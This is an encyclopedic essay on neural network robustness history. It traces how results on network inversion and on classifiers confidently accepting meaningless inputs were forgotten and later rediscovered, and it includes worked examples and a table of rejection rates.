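# Forgotten and rediscovered results in neural network robustness research

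## What it means for a result to be forgotten and rediscovered

Research on neural network robustness studies how a trained network behaves on inputs that differ from its training examples. Several findings appear twice in the literature, first in work on small networks between 1986 and the late 1990s, and again after 2009, when researchers turned to much larger networks. Some of the later papers credit the earlier work, but others do not mention it.

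One such pair concerns meaningless images. In *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Vasconcelos (1995) showed that networks built to read digits accept random patterns as digits with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images that no person could recognise but that a much larger network classified as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Their main reference list includes neither the thesis nor the papers from 1989 to 1993 that Vasconcelos built on. The later result may well be a rediscovery, but neither the missing references nor the similarity between the two abstracts is enough to establish that.

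### What the networks compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The multilayer perceptron, the standard design of the 1980s and 1990s, arranges simple units in layers. Each unit j multiplies the outputs oᵢ of the layer below by its weights wⱼᵢ, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ oᵢ and oⱼ = f(netⱼ)

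A common choice for f is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿᵉᵗ), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. In a network that reads digits, the bottom layer holds the pixel values and the top layer has ten units, one per digit. The unit with the highest output gives the answer, and people usually treat that output as the network's confidence.

Training sets the weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares each output oⱼ with its target tⱼ and computes an error, E = ½ Σⱼ (tⱼ − oⱼ)². It then needs to know, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower E. Backpropagation delivers all of these slopes in one backward sweep. For a unit in the top layer the error signal is

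δⱼ = (tⱼ − oⱼ) f′(netⱼ)

where f′ is the slope of the curve. A unit in a middle ("hidden") layer has no target of its own, so the algorithm assembles its signal from the signals of the units above it:

δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

The program then changes each weight by η δⱼ oᵢ, where η is a small step size, and repeats the procedure over many examples. The procedure requires f to have a usable slope. Earlier networks used an all-or-nothing threshold for f, and Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, calls the switch to a smooth curve crucial to the solution.

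The backward sweep can continue to the inputs. With the weights fixed, it gives the slope of the error with respect to each input value xᵢ, which is −Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ, summed over the units that receive that input. This slope is the input gradient, which much of the robustness literature, old and new, relies on. One can compute it for an output as easily as for the error. Suppose a single logistic unit has weights 2 and −1 and both inputs are 1. The weighted sum is 1, the output is about 0.73, and the slope of the logistic curve there is about 0.20. The input gradient of the output is therefore about 0.39 for the first input and −0.20 for the second, so raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by roughly 0.04. For an image classifier, a researcher can use the same arithmetic to find which pixels to brighten or darken to push the network toward a chosen answer.

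"Robustness" has had several meanings. Vasconcelos used the word for how reliably a network handles inputs that belong to none of its training classes. In deep learning papers since about 2014, it more often means resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. Other researchers want a proof that no input within a given range can change the network's answer. These are different problems, since a network that rejects every meaningless pattern may still misclassify a photograph with a few altered pixels.

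### A short chronology

Neural networks have gone out of favour twice. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1962 had a single layer of adjustable weights and could separate two classes only if a flat boundary ran between them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* focused on such limits, and for more than a decade afterwards few people worked on neural networks. Olazaran describes this as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. It reopened mainly because of the account of backpropagation that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. A decade of active research followed, under the name connectionism.

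From the late 1990s, most machine learning researchers preferred support vector machines and other methods to neural networks. Neural networks regained favor in 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, soon became the field's main focus. Roughly fifteen years therefore separate the last early connectionist work from most of the modern papers that resemble it.

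### Forgotten, rediscovered, revived

A forgotten result is a published finding that later work on the same question neither cites nor uses, although it applies. Unpublished findings do not count, because other researchers never knew them. For example, the eighteenth-century English chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other people made the same discoveries after his death, as an essay on the sociologist Robert Merton in *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Findings that do not apply to the later work are also excluded. A claim about networks with eighty hidden units may be false of networks with millions, in which case later researchers lose nothing by ignoring it.

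A result is rediscovered when later authors reach it without knowing of the earlier finding, and revived when they take it up again and credit its source. The text of the finding may be identical in both cases.

Sociologists and librarians have studied several phenomena that are easily confused with forgetting. One is independent simultaneous discovery. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people would make if left to themselves, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, counts as multiples both discoveries made at almost the same moment and discoveries made again years later by someone who had not heard of the first. Only the later ones involve forgetting,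 because two people who reach a result in the same year have no earlier result to look up.

Merton explained late rediscoveries by arguing that publishing a discovery does not ensure that it enters science. It can go unnoticed among everything else in print, and someone must then publish it again. He therefore doubted that duplicated work is always wasteful, since several independent versions are more likely to be noticed than one. He found the same pattern in his own subject, where writers had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for centuries, mostly without adding to it.

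Obliteration by incorporation is another related phenomenon, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Cosmologists rarely cite Einstein's papers on relativity, and programmers who train a network with backpropagation today call a library routine and cite nobody. These missing citations are a sign of success because the ideas are in daily use, whereas a forgotten result is no longer used or cited.

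In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, Van Raan (2004) gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that go nearly uncited for years and then attract a burst of citations. He classed a paper as deeply asleep if it averaged at most one citation a year over a period of five to ten years, and then counted its citations over the next four years. Of about a million articles from 1988, only 41 slept deeply for ten years and then drew between 21 and 30 citations over the next four.

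His most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by L. J. Romans, which nobody but its author cited for ten years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski found the same phenomenon. A colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably helped by working at the institute where it was written, and Polchinski cited it. So a result can be rediscovered first, and the original paper revived within months.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that fixed thresholds make such papers look rarer than they are, and proposed a "beauty coefficient" B that has no thresholds. B compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year. For each year up to the peak, the gap between the line and the actual count is divided by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero), and B is the sum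 of these values. A paper with no citations until the tenth year after publication, when it gets 20, scores 90, while a paper whose citations rise by the same amount each year to the same peak scores 0.

Across 22 million papers, Ke and colleagues found a continuous spread of scores, with no clear cutoff separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. The highest scorers often became important in a discipline other than their own. One of them, a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on what is now called principal component analysis, received little attention for more than a century. Ke and colleagues disagree with van Raan less than it sounds, since he also described a continuous distribution. He repeated the point in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), which extended the search to applied work in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science.

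These measures are seriously limited for studying forgotten results because they detect a sleeping paper only once others start citing it. If later researchers repeat a finding without citing the original, the original's citation count stays flat and its B stays low. Citation data therefore misses rediscoveries that nobody has noticed. Someone has to read both papers to find them.

### Four tests

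Reading both papers comes down to four tests.

1. Did the later authors ask the same question?
2. Did they use the same method?
3. Did they reach the same finding?
4. Was the earlier source unknown to them?

A case that passes all four tests is a rediscovery. If it passes the first three and the later authors credit the source, it is a revival. If the question or the finding differs, the later work only resembles the earlier work, even if the equations look alike. The method test is less decisive because different methods can lead to the same finding, but it shows how much of the earlier work could have been reused.

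The last test is the hardest to apply, because a missing citation shows at most that the authors didn't use the earlier work in their paper, not that they had never heard of it. They may have read it and thought it irrelevant to their larger networks, cut the citation for space, or picked up the idea in conversation without learning where it came from. A statement by the authors, or a citation in something else they wrote at the time, would be better evidence.

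Scientists' own statements about priority also need care, because scientists do not like to learn that someone got there before them. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biography says its subject cared nothing for priority, it will probably describe a priority dispute a few pages later. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a survey of writing on the history of machine learning, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog similarly warn that histories by practitioners dwell on the parts of the past closest to their authors. For many pairs of papers, the fourth test will have no firm answer, and we can say only that the later paper repeated the finding without crediting the earlier one.

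### The tests applied to backpropagation

Backpropagation is the field's best-known priority question, and the candidates for it fare quite differently.

In his 1970 master's thesis, the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa worked out how to go backward through a long calculation to find the slope of its result with respect to every intermediate step. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the same method in 1986, but they used it to make neural networks learn, so their question and finding were different. Engineers in optimal control had also long used the same calculation. Yann LeCun, who proposed his own version for neural networks, conceded in a 1988 passage that Olazaran quotes: "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm." This case is a shared method rather than a rediscovery under the first and third tests.

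In 1985, LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States both described techniques similar to the one Rumelhart's group developed. Rumelhart later said that his group learned of their work only after developing its own, and the three parties never had an open dispute. This was a case of simultaneous discovery, not the rediscovery of a forgotten result.

Paul Werbos's case is much harder to classify. In 1972, as a doctoral student at Harvard, he wrote a twenty-page paper on training multilayer perceptrons with a method he called dynamic feedback. By his account, a Harvard scientist he respected told him that it would work but was not important enough for a thesis. So his 1974 dissertation applied the method to political science, in models that predicted nationalism, and only mentioned its possible use in neural networks. He told Minsky that he could train multilayer networks, but said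 that Minsky was not interested. Around 1981 he proposed the project to Charles Smith at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and got no funding. Smith then moved to a foundation that helped fund the research group around Rumelhart.

Werbos passes the test of method. He partly passes the test of question because, although his dissertation is about something else, the 1972 paper and a conference paper he gave in 1981 were both written with networks in mind. He also partly passes the test of finding because he had the procedure but not the trained networks, which came from Rumelhart's group. On the fourth test, the two men's accounts conflict. Werbos told Olazaran that he accused nobody of plagiarism but believed the idea had spread from him by word of mouth, and he recalled a stranger at a party near Harvard who had already heard of it. Rumelhart denied this, saying, "I never heard of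 the man until well after we published". Olazaran left the claim as an allegation, and nothing he reports would settle it.

Olazaran also thought the argument was badly posed. In his view, researchers decide what counts as a discovery when a controversy closes, so a discovery is not an event with a date. He thought Werbos lacked the allies to keep his method alive in a field that had dismissed neural networks. That is a fair account of why nobody took up the method, but it leaves the narrower question of who knew what and when, which doesn't require a theory of discovery or a winner.

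Werbos's method fits the definition of a forgotten result between 1974 and the mid-1980s, because other people were trying to train multilayer networks and did not use his procedure, although it applied. Rumelhart's group probably rediscovered it. Werbos received credit within a few years, and by 1995 Vasconcelos was tracing the basic idea to Werbos's dissertation as a matter of routine, listing Parker and LeCun alongside Rumelhart's group.

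## Network inversion: searching for the input that gives a chosen output

Inverting a network takes nearly the same calculation as training one. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that any two of a network's input, weights and output can be used to solve for the third. A forward pass computes the output from the input and weights. Training uses backpropagation to find weights that produce a desired output from a given input. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and can use the same backward pass to find an input that produces the desired output.

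Researchers have wanted such inputs for two reasons. Some want to inspect the network, for example to see what a digit reader counts as an 8 without guessing which images to test. Others have a network that predicts the result of an action, such as where a robot arm ends up when its joints turn, and need the action that gives a particular result.

### The algorithm

1. Freeze the weights of the trained network and choose a target output, for example 1 for the "8" unit and 0 for the other nine.
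2. Choose a starting input. Vasconcelos used random patterns of on and off pixels.
3. Run the network forward and compare its output with the target.
4. Pass the error signals δ back through the layers, as in training, and on to the inputs.
5. Change each input value slightly in the direction that lowers the error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the error falls below a chosen limit.

Step 5 follows the input gradient of the error downhill. For input i the update is

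xᵢ ← xᵢ + η Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ

where η is again the step size.

Nothing in this formula keeps a pixel between 0 and 1, and after enough steps many pixels will have values that no image can have. The remedy in Vasconcelos's thesis is to treat each input as if it were itself the output of a logistic unit. The program stores an auxiliary number uᵢ for each pixel, computes the pixel as xᵢ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘⁱ), and updates uᵢ instead of xᵢ:

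uᵢ ← uᵢ + η xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ

To start from a given image, the method first computes uᵢ = −ln(1/xᵢ − 1) for each pixel xᵢ. The auxiliary number uᵢ can then take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1. However, the gradient with respect to uᵢ includes the factor xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is close to zero when a pixel is almost fully on or off, so such pixels hardly change.

### A worked example

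As an example, suppose a network has two inputs and one logistic unit, and its output is σ(2x₁ − x₂), where σ is the logistic function. The starting input is (0, 0), the target output is 1, and the step size is 4. The error is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

At the start the weighted sum is 0 and the output is 0.5. The slope of the curve there is 0.25, so the error signal is δ = (1 − 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.125. The first input changes by 4 × 0.125 × 2 = 1 and the second by 4 × 0.125 × (−1) = −0.5. The new input is (1, −0.5), its weighted sum is 2.5, and the output is 0.92.

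A second step raises the output only to 0.93, because the error and the slope have both shrunk. The output can never reach exactly 1, so step 6 needs a limit.

The answer is also not unique. Every input on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.5, such as (1.25, 0), has the same weighted sum and so gives the same output. Which of these inputs the search finds depends on where it starts. If it starts from (0.25, 0.5), where the weighted sum is also 0, it takes the same step and lands on (1.25, 0).

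Sometimes no permitted input gives the chosen output. If both inputs have to stay between 0 and 1, the largest possible weighted sum is 2, at (1, 0). The output there is 0.88, so an output of 0.92 is impossible.

### Early uses, 1986 to 1999

Williams tried the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network by Sejnowski and Rosenberg that converted written text into speech sounds. NETtalk took in seven characters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one. Williams cut the window to three characters and trained his version on seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. He then froze the weights and adjusted the letter inputs to recover the spellings of words from their sounds. The letter units all started at the same low value, typically 0.1, and about 50 steps at a rate of 0.1 brought the output close to the target sound. He took the letter with the highest value in each position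 as the answer.

The sounds arrived one at a time, and after each one Williams shifted the letters one place to the left and continued from there. This made the vowels difficult. "Was" and "won" begin with the same two sounds, and after the second sound the leading letters spelled "wos". The last consonant determined whether the vowel was an a or an o, and in every test of this kind the correct vowel was clearly ahead once that consonant had arrived. Williams omitted the formulas for brevity, but noted that the problem generally has many solutions and suggested looking for the one nearest to a given starting point.

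Three years later, Linden and Kindermann (1989), working at the German research institute GMD, developed the same search for any continuous multilayer network in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They reported that the result is not unique and depends on the starting point. They mainly wanted to examine networks by detecting features and testing reliability. Inverting a digit-recognition network tends to produce random-looking patterns, and they went on to train networks to reject such patterns.

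Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, wrote that Williams introduced the algorithm and that Linden and Kindermann independently rediscovered it. Linden (1992) had given a similar account in *Re: Network Inversion*, his reply to Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University, who in August 1992 had asked a Usenet discussion group for papers on the subject. Linden provided a "small history" and twenty references. He named Williams's paper as the first he had found, and said that others, including his own group, had seen the potential of inversion independently.

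This case passes all four tests for a rediscovery. Both papers look for an input that gives a chosen output, both use gradient descent, and both note that there are many answers. The evidence for the fourth test is Linden's own word, which is easier to believe because he gave it while conceding priority to Williams. Linden wrongly wrote that Williams used the NETtalk database, when the training set was seven words. Vasconcelos later credited Williams with describing how to investigate false patterns by inversion, a subject that Williams's paper does not cover.

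Linden's history also lists what people had done with inversion by 1992:

- Miikkulainen and Dyer passed the error back to the input layer to learn good codes for the inputs themselves.
- Thrun, Möller and Linden inverted a network that predicted the results of actions, and used it to plan ahead in tracking a target and balancing a pole on a cart.
- Hwang and colleagues used inversion to choose new training examples near the boundaries between classes.
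- Hoskins and colleagues applied it to inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put a robot arm in a given position.
- Thrun and Möller modelled how well an autonomous agent knew its surroundings, then searched for inputs with low predicted competence, to send the agent where it knew least.

DeMers (1992), replying under the same subject line, said that control engineers knew the method well. He added that with n inputs and m outputs, the solutions normally form surfaces of n − m dimensions. In the worked example, they form a line. For Vasconcelos's digit reader, with 384 pixels and ten outputs, they would form a 374-dimensional surface, which leaves a great deal of room for images that look nothing like a digit.

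The two men disagreed about a method that inverts a network without searching. In *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, Rossen (1990) worked back through the network one layer at a time, undoing each curve with its inverse function and each set of weights with a pseudo-inverse. A pseudo-inverse is a matrix that picks, from all the inputs that give the required weighted sums, the one closest to zero. In the worked example, the inverse curve turns 0.92 back into 2.5, the pseudo-inverse of the weights (2, −1) is (0.4, −0.2), and multiplying the two gives the input (1, −0.5). Adding any multiple of (1, 2) to this input leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so adding a quarter of (1, 2) gives another solution, (1.25, 0). Rossen proposed choosing whichever solution best suits the application.

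Linden objected that direct calculation seemed impossible when many inputs share one output, and that Rossen had ignored thresholds, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. DeMers replied that you just have to select one of the inputs, and called this "a regularization problem". He was right, since the pseudo-inverse selects one. Rossen's equations do omit thresholds, but subtracting them before undoing the weights would fix this.

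Rossen himself raised a more serious difficulty. The curve can be inverted only for values within its range, so the calculation can break down partway through the network. If the weights amplify some directions much more than others, even a small change in the target can cause this. He presented the theory without experiments.

Inversion also became a menu item in SNNS, the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator. Mamier (1992) wrote the code and labelled it the "Kindermann/Linden-inversion-method". *The Algorithm* (1995), a page of the manual, describes the same loop of forward and backward passes. Another page, *Inversion Display*, documents a setting that pulls the search towards a chosen pattern. If that pattern is all zeros, the result has fewer active pixels, which helps show which pixels the network needs.

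The same page shows a sample run in which the error fell only from 0.4997 at cycle 50 to 0.4990 at cycle 250, then reached zero by cycle 269. The slope factor in the error signal probably explains the delay, because the logistic curve is almost flat when an output is stuck near 0, so almost no error signal gets through. The manual calls the algorithm "very unstable" because one run may converge while another with slightly different settings goes on indefinitely.

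Linden and Kindermann had already used a pull towards a chosen pattern in 1989, and Lu and colleagues thought it a mistake. The search then minimises

E + λ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the chosen pattern and λ sets the strength of the pull. Unless x̄ happens to give the target output already, the two terms work against each other, and the result satisfies neither. On a small network with six inputs, the search had still not converged after 10,000 steps, even with a weak pull.

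Lu and colleagues instead made the target output a strict condition and minimised the distance to x̄ among the inputs that met it. Their formulation can also find the smallest or largest value that a particular input may take, which the plain search cannot do. However, it needs more memory and time, and they acknowledged that the plain search is faster when any solution will do.

### The return in deep learning

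In 2009, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues looked for images that show what individual units in a deep network respond to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did the same for image classifiers in 2013. Both groups used activation maximisation, which changes the image to make one chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, instead of aiming for a target output. Researchers now usually call this process feature visualisation.

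Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, went back to inversion with a target. They wanted to know how much information about a photograph survives at each layer of a network. They ran a photograph x₀ through the network, recorded the values Φ(x₀) at one layer, and then started from random noise and searched for an image x that gave the same values. In simplified form, they minimised

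‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the familiar squared error, which they could measure at any layer. The second, R, is an image prior, a penalty on images that do not look natural. They used two priors together. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps the values from growing too large. The other adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches over speckle. An earlier version of the smoothness penalty left isolated spikes in the image. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

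Their network closely reproduced AlexNet. Its input was a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers, whereas the input to Williams's network had at most 24. They inverted every layer for 100 photographs not used in training. They measured the error as the remaining mismatch divided by the average distance between the layer's values for different photographs. With the priors they chose for each layer, the error rarely exceeded 20%.

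The reconstructions from the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, looked like blurrier versions of the original photograph. Those from the last few layers contained recognisable parts in the wrong arrangement. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos of different sizes in different places. The network responds to all of these images in nearly the same way, so its last layers evidently keep rough information about what is in the picture but lose much of the information about where it is.

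The images were recognisable in large part because of the priors. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the smoothness penalty a hundredfold, the images matched the chosen output more closely, with the average error at the last layer falling from 8.5% to 5.3%, but they hardly resembled photographs. One would expect this from DeMers's count of dimensions, since most of the images that produce the chosen output are not natural ones.

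In the worked example, the "typical input" depends heavily on the prior. Among all the inputs with an output of 0.92, a penalty on large values favours (1, −0.5), while a penalty on the difference between the two input values favours (2.5, 2.5). A recognisable reconstruction therefore partly reflects the researcher's assumptions. Mahendran and Vedaldi were open about this, and chose the strength of the smoothness penalty partly by looking at the results.

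A practical reason for accepting the trade is that a search without a prior can reach the target output through changes too small to see, leaving the picture as meaningless as it started. *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs* (2021) points out that such changes can completely alter a classifier's output.

Later methods build the prior into how they represent the image. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes one that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2017. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts the strengths of wave patterns that add up to the image, with the usual correlations between colours removed. It also shifts the image at random by up to one pixel before each forward pass, so a pattern that works only in one exact position gives no lasting improvement. A logistic curve keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The 2023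 version makes 512 passes.

Even a clear image can be misleading. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, noted that an image made to excite one feature usually excites others as well. Stripes may excite a stripe detector and a cross detector equally, so the image alone does not show which detector it was made for. *Feature induction by backpropagation* describes a search, using a much smaller network, for a prototype of each digit on a seven-segment display. The prototypes kept only some of the features of the real digits, although theory had suggested that they would keep more. A visualisation can leave out features that every real example has because the network does not need them.

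Much recent work aims to make the search more dependable. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) repeats a complaint made in the SNNS manual almost thirty years earlier, that gradient descent on the input is slow and unstable. It proposes training a second network, a generator, to produce many varied inputs for each chosen output, so that the result no longer depends on a single starting point.

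*A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) still searches for the input, but solves for the values at every hidden layer at the same time. It also allows for noise in the target output. The paper proves that the method converges even when the units' activation functions have no usable slope at some points. The researchers believe this is the first such proof without restrictive assumptions. In 1999, Lu and colleagues had also written the layers as a set of simultaneous equations, but they found no efficient way to solve them directly.

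### How the modern work fares on the four tests

Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion revives an earlier method. They cite Williams, Linden and Kindermann, and Lu and colleagues for similar algorithms, and correctly say that the earlier work had neither natural image priors nor the current generation of deep networks. Linden and Kindermann had already used a penalty in 1989, but a penalty that describes what photographs look like was new. The findings about what each layer retains were also new, because nobody in the 1980s had a network of this kind to invert. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) also lists Williams's paper and Linden and Kindermann's among its references.

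Activation maximisation is harder to classify. It uses the same method as inversion, following the gradient with respect to the input, but its goal is slightly different because the researcher chooses a unit to excite instead of a target output. In practice the difference is small. Setting a target of exactly 1 for a logistic unit, as in the worked example, also pushes its output as high as it will go, and Linden and Kindermann had already proposed inversion for detecting features.

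The fourth test is inconclusive here. Andrea Vedaldi co-wrote the 2013 paper with Simonyan and credited Williams a year later. He therefore knew of Williams's work by the end of 2014, but this doesn't show whether he knew of it in 2013, or whether Erhan's group did in 2009.

Vasconcelos and the SNNS programmers used the logistic curve to keep pixels in range in the 1990s, and the 2017 recipe also uses it. The similarity is probably a coincidence, and it isn't evidence that anyone had read the earlier work. The curve is such a standard way to map an unrestricted number into a fixed range that two groups could easily arrive at it separately.

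## Confident answers to meaningless inputs

When a researcher inverts a digit reader without an image prior, the search usually ends at a pattern of speckles that the network classifies as a digit with high confidence. Such a pattern is a rubbish input, one that belongs to none of the classes in the training data. Rubbish can also reach a network by accident. Vasconcelos gives the example of the "dog-paw test", which he took from a 1992 report by Smieja and Mühlenbein. A dog puts its paw on the drawing board of an unattended digit reader. The system should reject the paw print, but a multilayer perceptron may read it as a 3.

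### Why networks accept rubbish

A logistic unit's output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs. All inputs with the same weighted sum lie on a flat surface, or hyperplane. The unit therefore divides the entire input space in two, and its output gets closer to 0 or 1 the further an input is from the dividing surface.

The unit from the inversion example, σ(2x₁ − x₂), gives 0.92 at the point (1, −0.5). Suppose all the training examples of one class lie close to that point. At (4, −2), far from any of them, the weighted sum is 10 and the output is 0.99995. The unit assigns higher confidence to this input than to a typical member of the class.

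A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores one point, its centre, and its output falls towards zero as the input moves away from that point. The output might be exp(−d²), for example, where d is the distance between the input and the centre. With this formula, a unit centred at (1, −0.5) outputs 1 at that point. At (4, −2), d² is 3² + 1.5² = 11.25, and the output is about 0.00001.

Multilayer perceptrons can also form closed boundaries by combining several hyperplanes, but ordinary training does not require them to. The error depends only on the training examples, so backpropagation puts hyperplanes in the gaps between classes and leaves the far side of each class open. Vasconcelos demonstrated this by training a network to separate two clusters of points on a plane. He then tested it on a grid covering the plane, rejecting any point where the two outputs differed by less than 0.65. The network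 rejected only points between the clusters and confidently classified nearly everything else, including points at the far edges of the grid. He got a similar result with nine clusters. When he surrounded the two clusters with extra points and trained the network to reject those points, it formed closed boundaries.

Surrounding a class is easy on a plane, but Vasconcelos used digit images of 16 by 24 pixels. There are 2³⁸⁴ (about 4 × 10¹¹⁵) possible black-and-white images of that size, too many for any training set to surround the digits among them.

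Early digit readers had a reject option, which let them decline to name any class. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described a system that rejected a small percentage of digits as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. A network that read zip codes the following year had an error rate of 1% after rejecting about 9% of the digits. The usual rule is to reject an input if the highest output is too low or too close to the second highest. This works for ambiguous digits, such as a 4 that could be a 9, because they lie near a boundary. But it would not reject the input (4, −2), whose output of 0.99995 would pass any practical threshold.

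### Early evidence, 1989 to 1998

Vasconcelos credits Linden and Kindermann with one of the first detailed studies of the problem. In 1989 they showed that a multilayer perceptron can classify completely random patterns as confidently as the best genuine examples. They also proposed negative training, in which the network trains on rubbish as well as the real classes. It can learn either to assign rubbish to an extra output unit or to keep all its ordinary outputs low.

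Inversion is a convenient way to generate such examples. Linden recalled in 1992 that the 1989 paper had suggested using inversion to find counterexamples near the class boundaries. A person would then supply the right answers, and retraining on the enlarged training set would move the boundaries. Linden's bibliography also lists a poster from the same conference, by Suddarth and Bourrely, with "negative training" among its keywords.

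Two years later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks* (Lee, 1991) compared these three kinds of classifier on a large set of digits. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training examples and gives a new input the most common class among the k closest. All three classifiers had similarly low error rates on digits. However, the backpropagation network could give "false positive" answers when the input was not a digit, while the radial-basis function (RBF) network's confidence was a better guide to which ambiguous inputs to reject. According to Vasconcelos, Lee also found that the nearest-neighbour and RBF classifiers readily rejected random shapes that the backpropagation network accepted. Both classifiers measure the distance from an input to stored points, so they can detect when the input is far from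 all of those points.

Lee's comparison also helps explain why people kept using backpropagation networks. The nearest-neighbour classifier needed a prohibitive amount of memory, and the RBF network needed more memory and more time per digit than the backpropagation network. Someone who expected only digits had little reason to use the extra memory or time to get better rejection of non-digits.

Bromley and Denker returned to negative training in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993). Denker had also co-written the 1988 paper on the zip-code reader. Vasconcelos wrote in 1995 that Smieja and Mühlenbein had "re-proposed" the idea in 1992 and that Bromley and Denker had then "re-used" it. The same remedy had appeared three times in four years, in a field that was still quite small.

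The rubbish class also had a place in LeNet-5, a well-known digit reader that Yann LeCun and his colleagues described in 1998. LeNet-5 used ordinary units in most of its layers but ended in ten RBF units. Each of these computed yᵢ, the squared distance between the 84 values in the layer below and a fixed code for one digit. One of its training criteria also allowed for the possibility that an image belonged to a background "rubbish" class, with probability

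P(rubbish) = exp(−j) / (exp(−j) + Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ))

where j is a positive constant. Suppose j is 4. If the values are at a squared distance of 1 from one digit's code and much further from the others, the probability of rubbish is about 5%. If the nearest code is at a squared distance of 10, it is 99.8%. This method needs no examples of rubbish. LeCun's group justified the RBF units with much the same argument as Vasconcelos, that they respond only within a limited region and untypical patterns probably fall outside it. The protection is incomplete, because the network measures distance among the 84 values and not among the pixels. A meaningless image will still pass if the earlier layers happen to map it close to a digit's code.

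### How well negative training worked

Vasconcelos measured the benefit of negative training on a network with 384 inputs, 80 hidden units and 10 outputs. He trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits from British postcodes and tested it on 2,000 others. He then gave it 7,800 handwritten letters, 300 of each, which it should have rejected. The network gave an answer only if its highest output exceeded the next highest by a chosen margin. For negative training, he generated random black-and-white patterns and taught a second network to reject them. He later ran the same tests on an RBF network.

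| Margin | Letters rejected: standard | Letters rejected: negative training | Letters rejected: RBF | Digits recognised: standard | Digits recognised: negative training | Digits recognised: RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.15 | 17% | 28% | 44% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 36% | 63% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 80.3% |
| 0.35 | 32% | 48% | 74% | 84.4% | 80.3% | 74.9% |
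| 0.45 | 46% | 56% | 82% | 80.8% | 79.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.55 | 48% | 53% | 89% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 55.8% |
| 0.65 | 64% | 60% | – | 72.9% | 78.4% | – |

At a margin of 0.15, negative training raised the share of letters rejected from 17% to 28%, but at 0.65 it lowered the share from 64% to 60%. These were the best results Vasconcelos obtained with the method, and he judged it unreliable. It works only if the random patterns happen to represent the regions where real rubbish inputs will fall, and in practice nobody knows those regions in advance.

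The results in the table are slightly more favourable to negative training than his assessment was. The network that rejected fewer letters at 0.65 also recognised more digits, 78.4% against 72.9%, so it was less strict at that setting. It is fairer to compare the networks at similar digit recognition rates. At around 80%, the standard network rejected 46% to 48% of the letters, the one with negative training 48% to 56%, and the RBF network 63%. Negative training therefore helped slightly, and RBF units helped much more.

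Differences of a few points may be due to chance, because the rows presumably come from separately trained networks. In the standard network's column, the share of digits recognised rises from 80.8% to 81.3% with a stricter margin, which could not happen if the network were fixed.

Letters are also unusually hard rubbish inputs to reject. At a margin of 0.25, the standard network accepted 288 of the 300 letter Os as zeros and 261 of the Zs as twos. No classifier could reject every handwritten O without also rejecting zeros.

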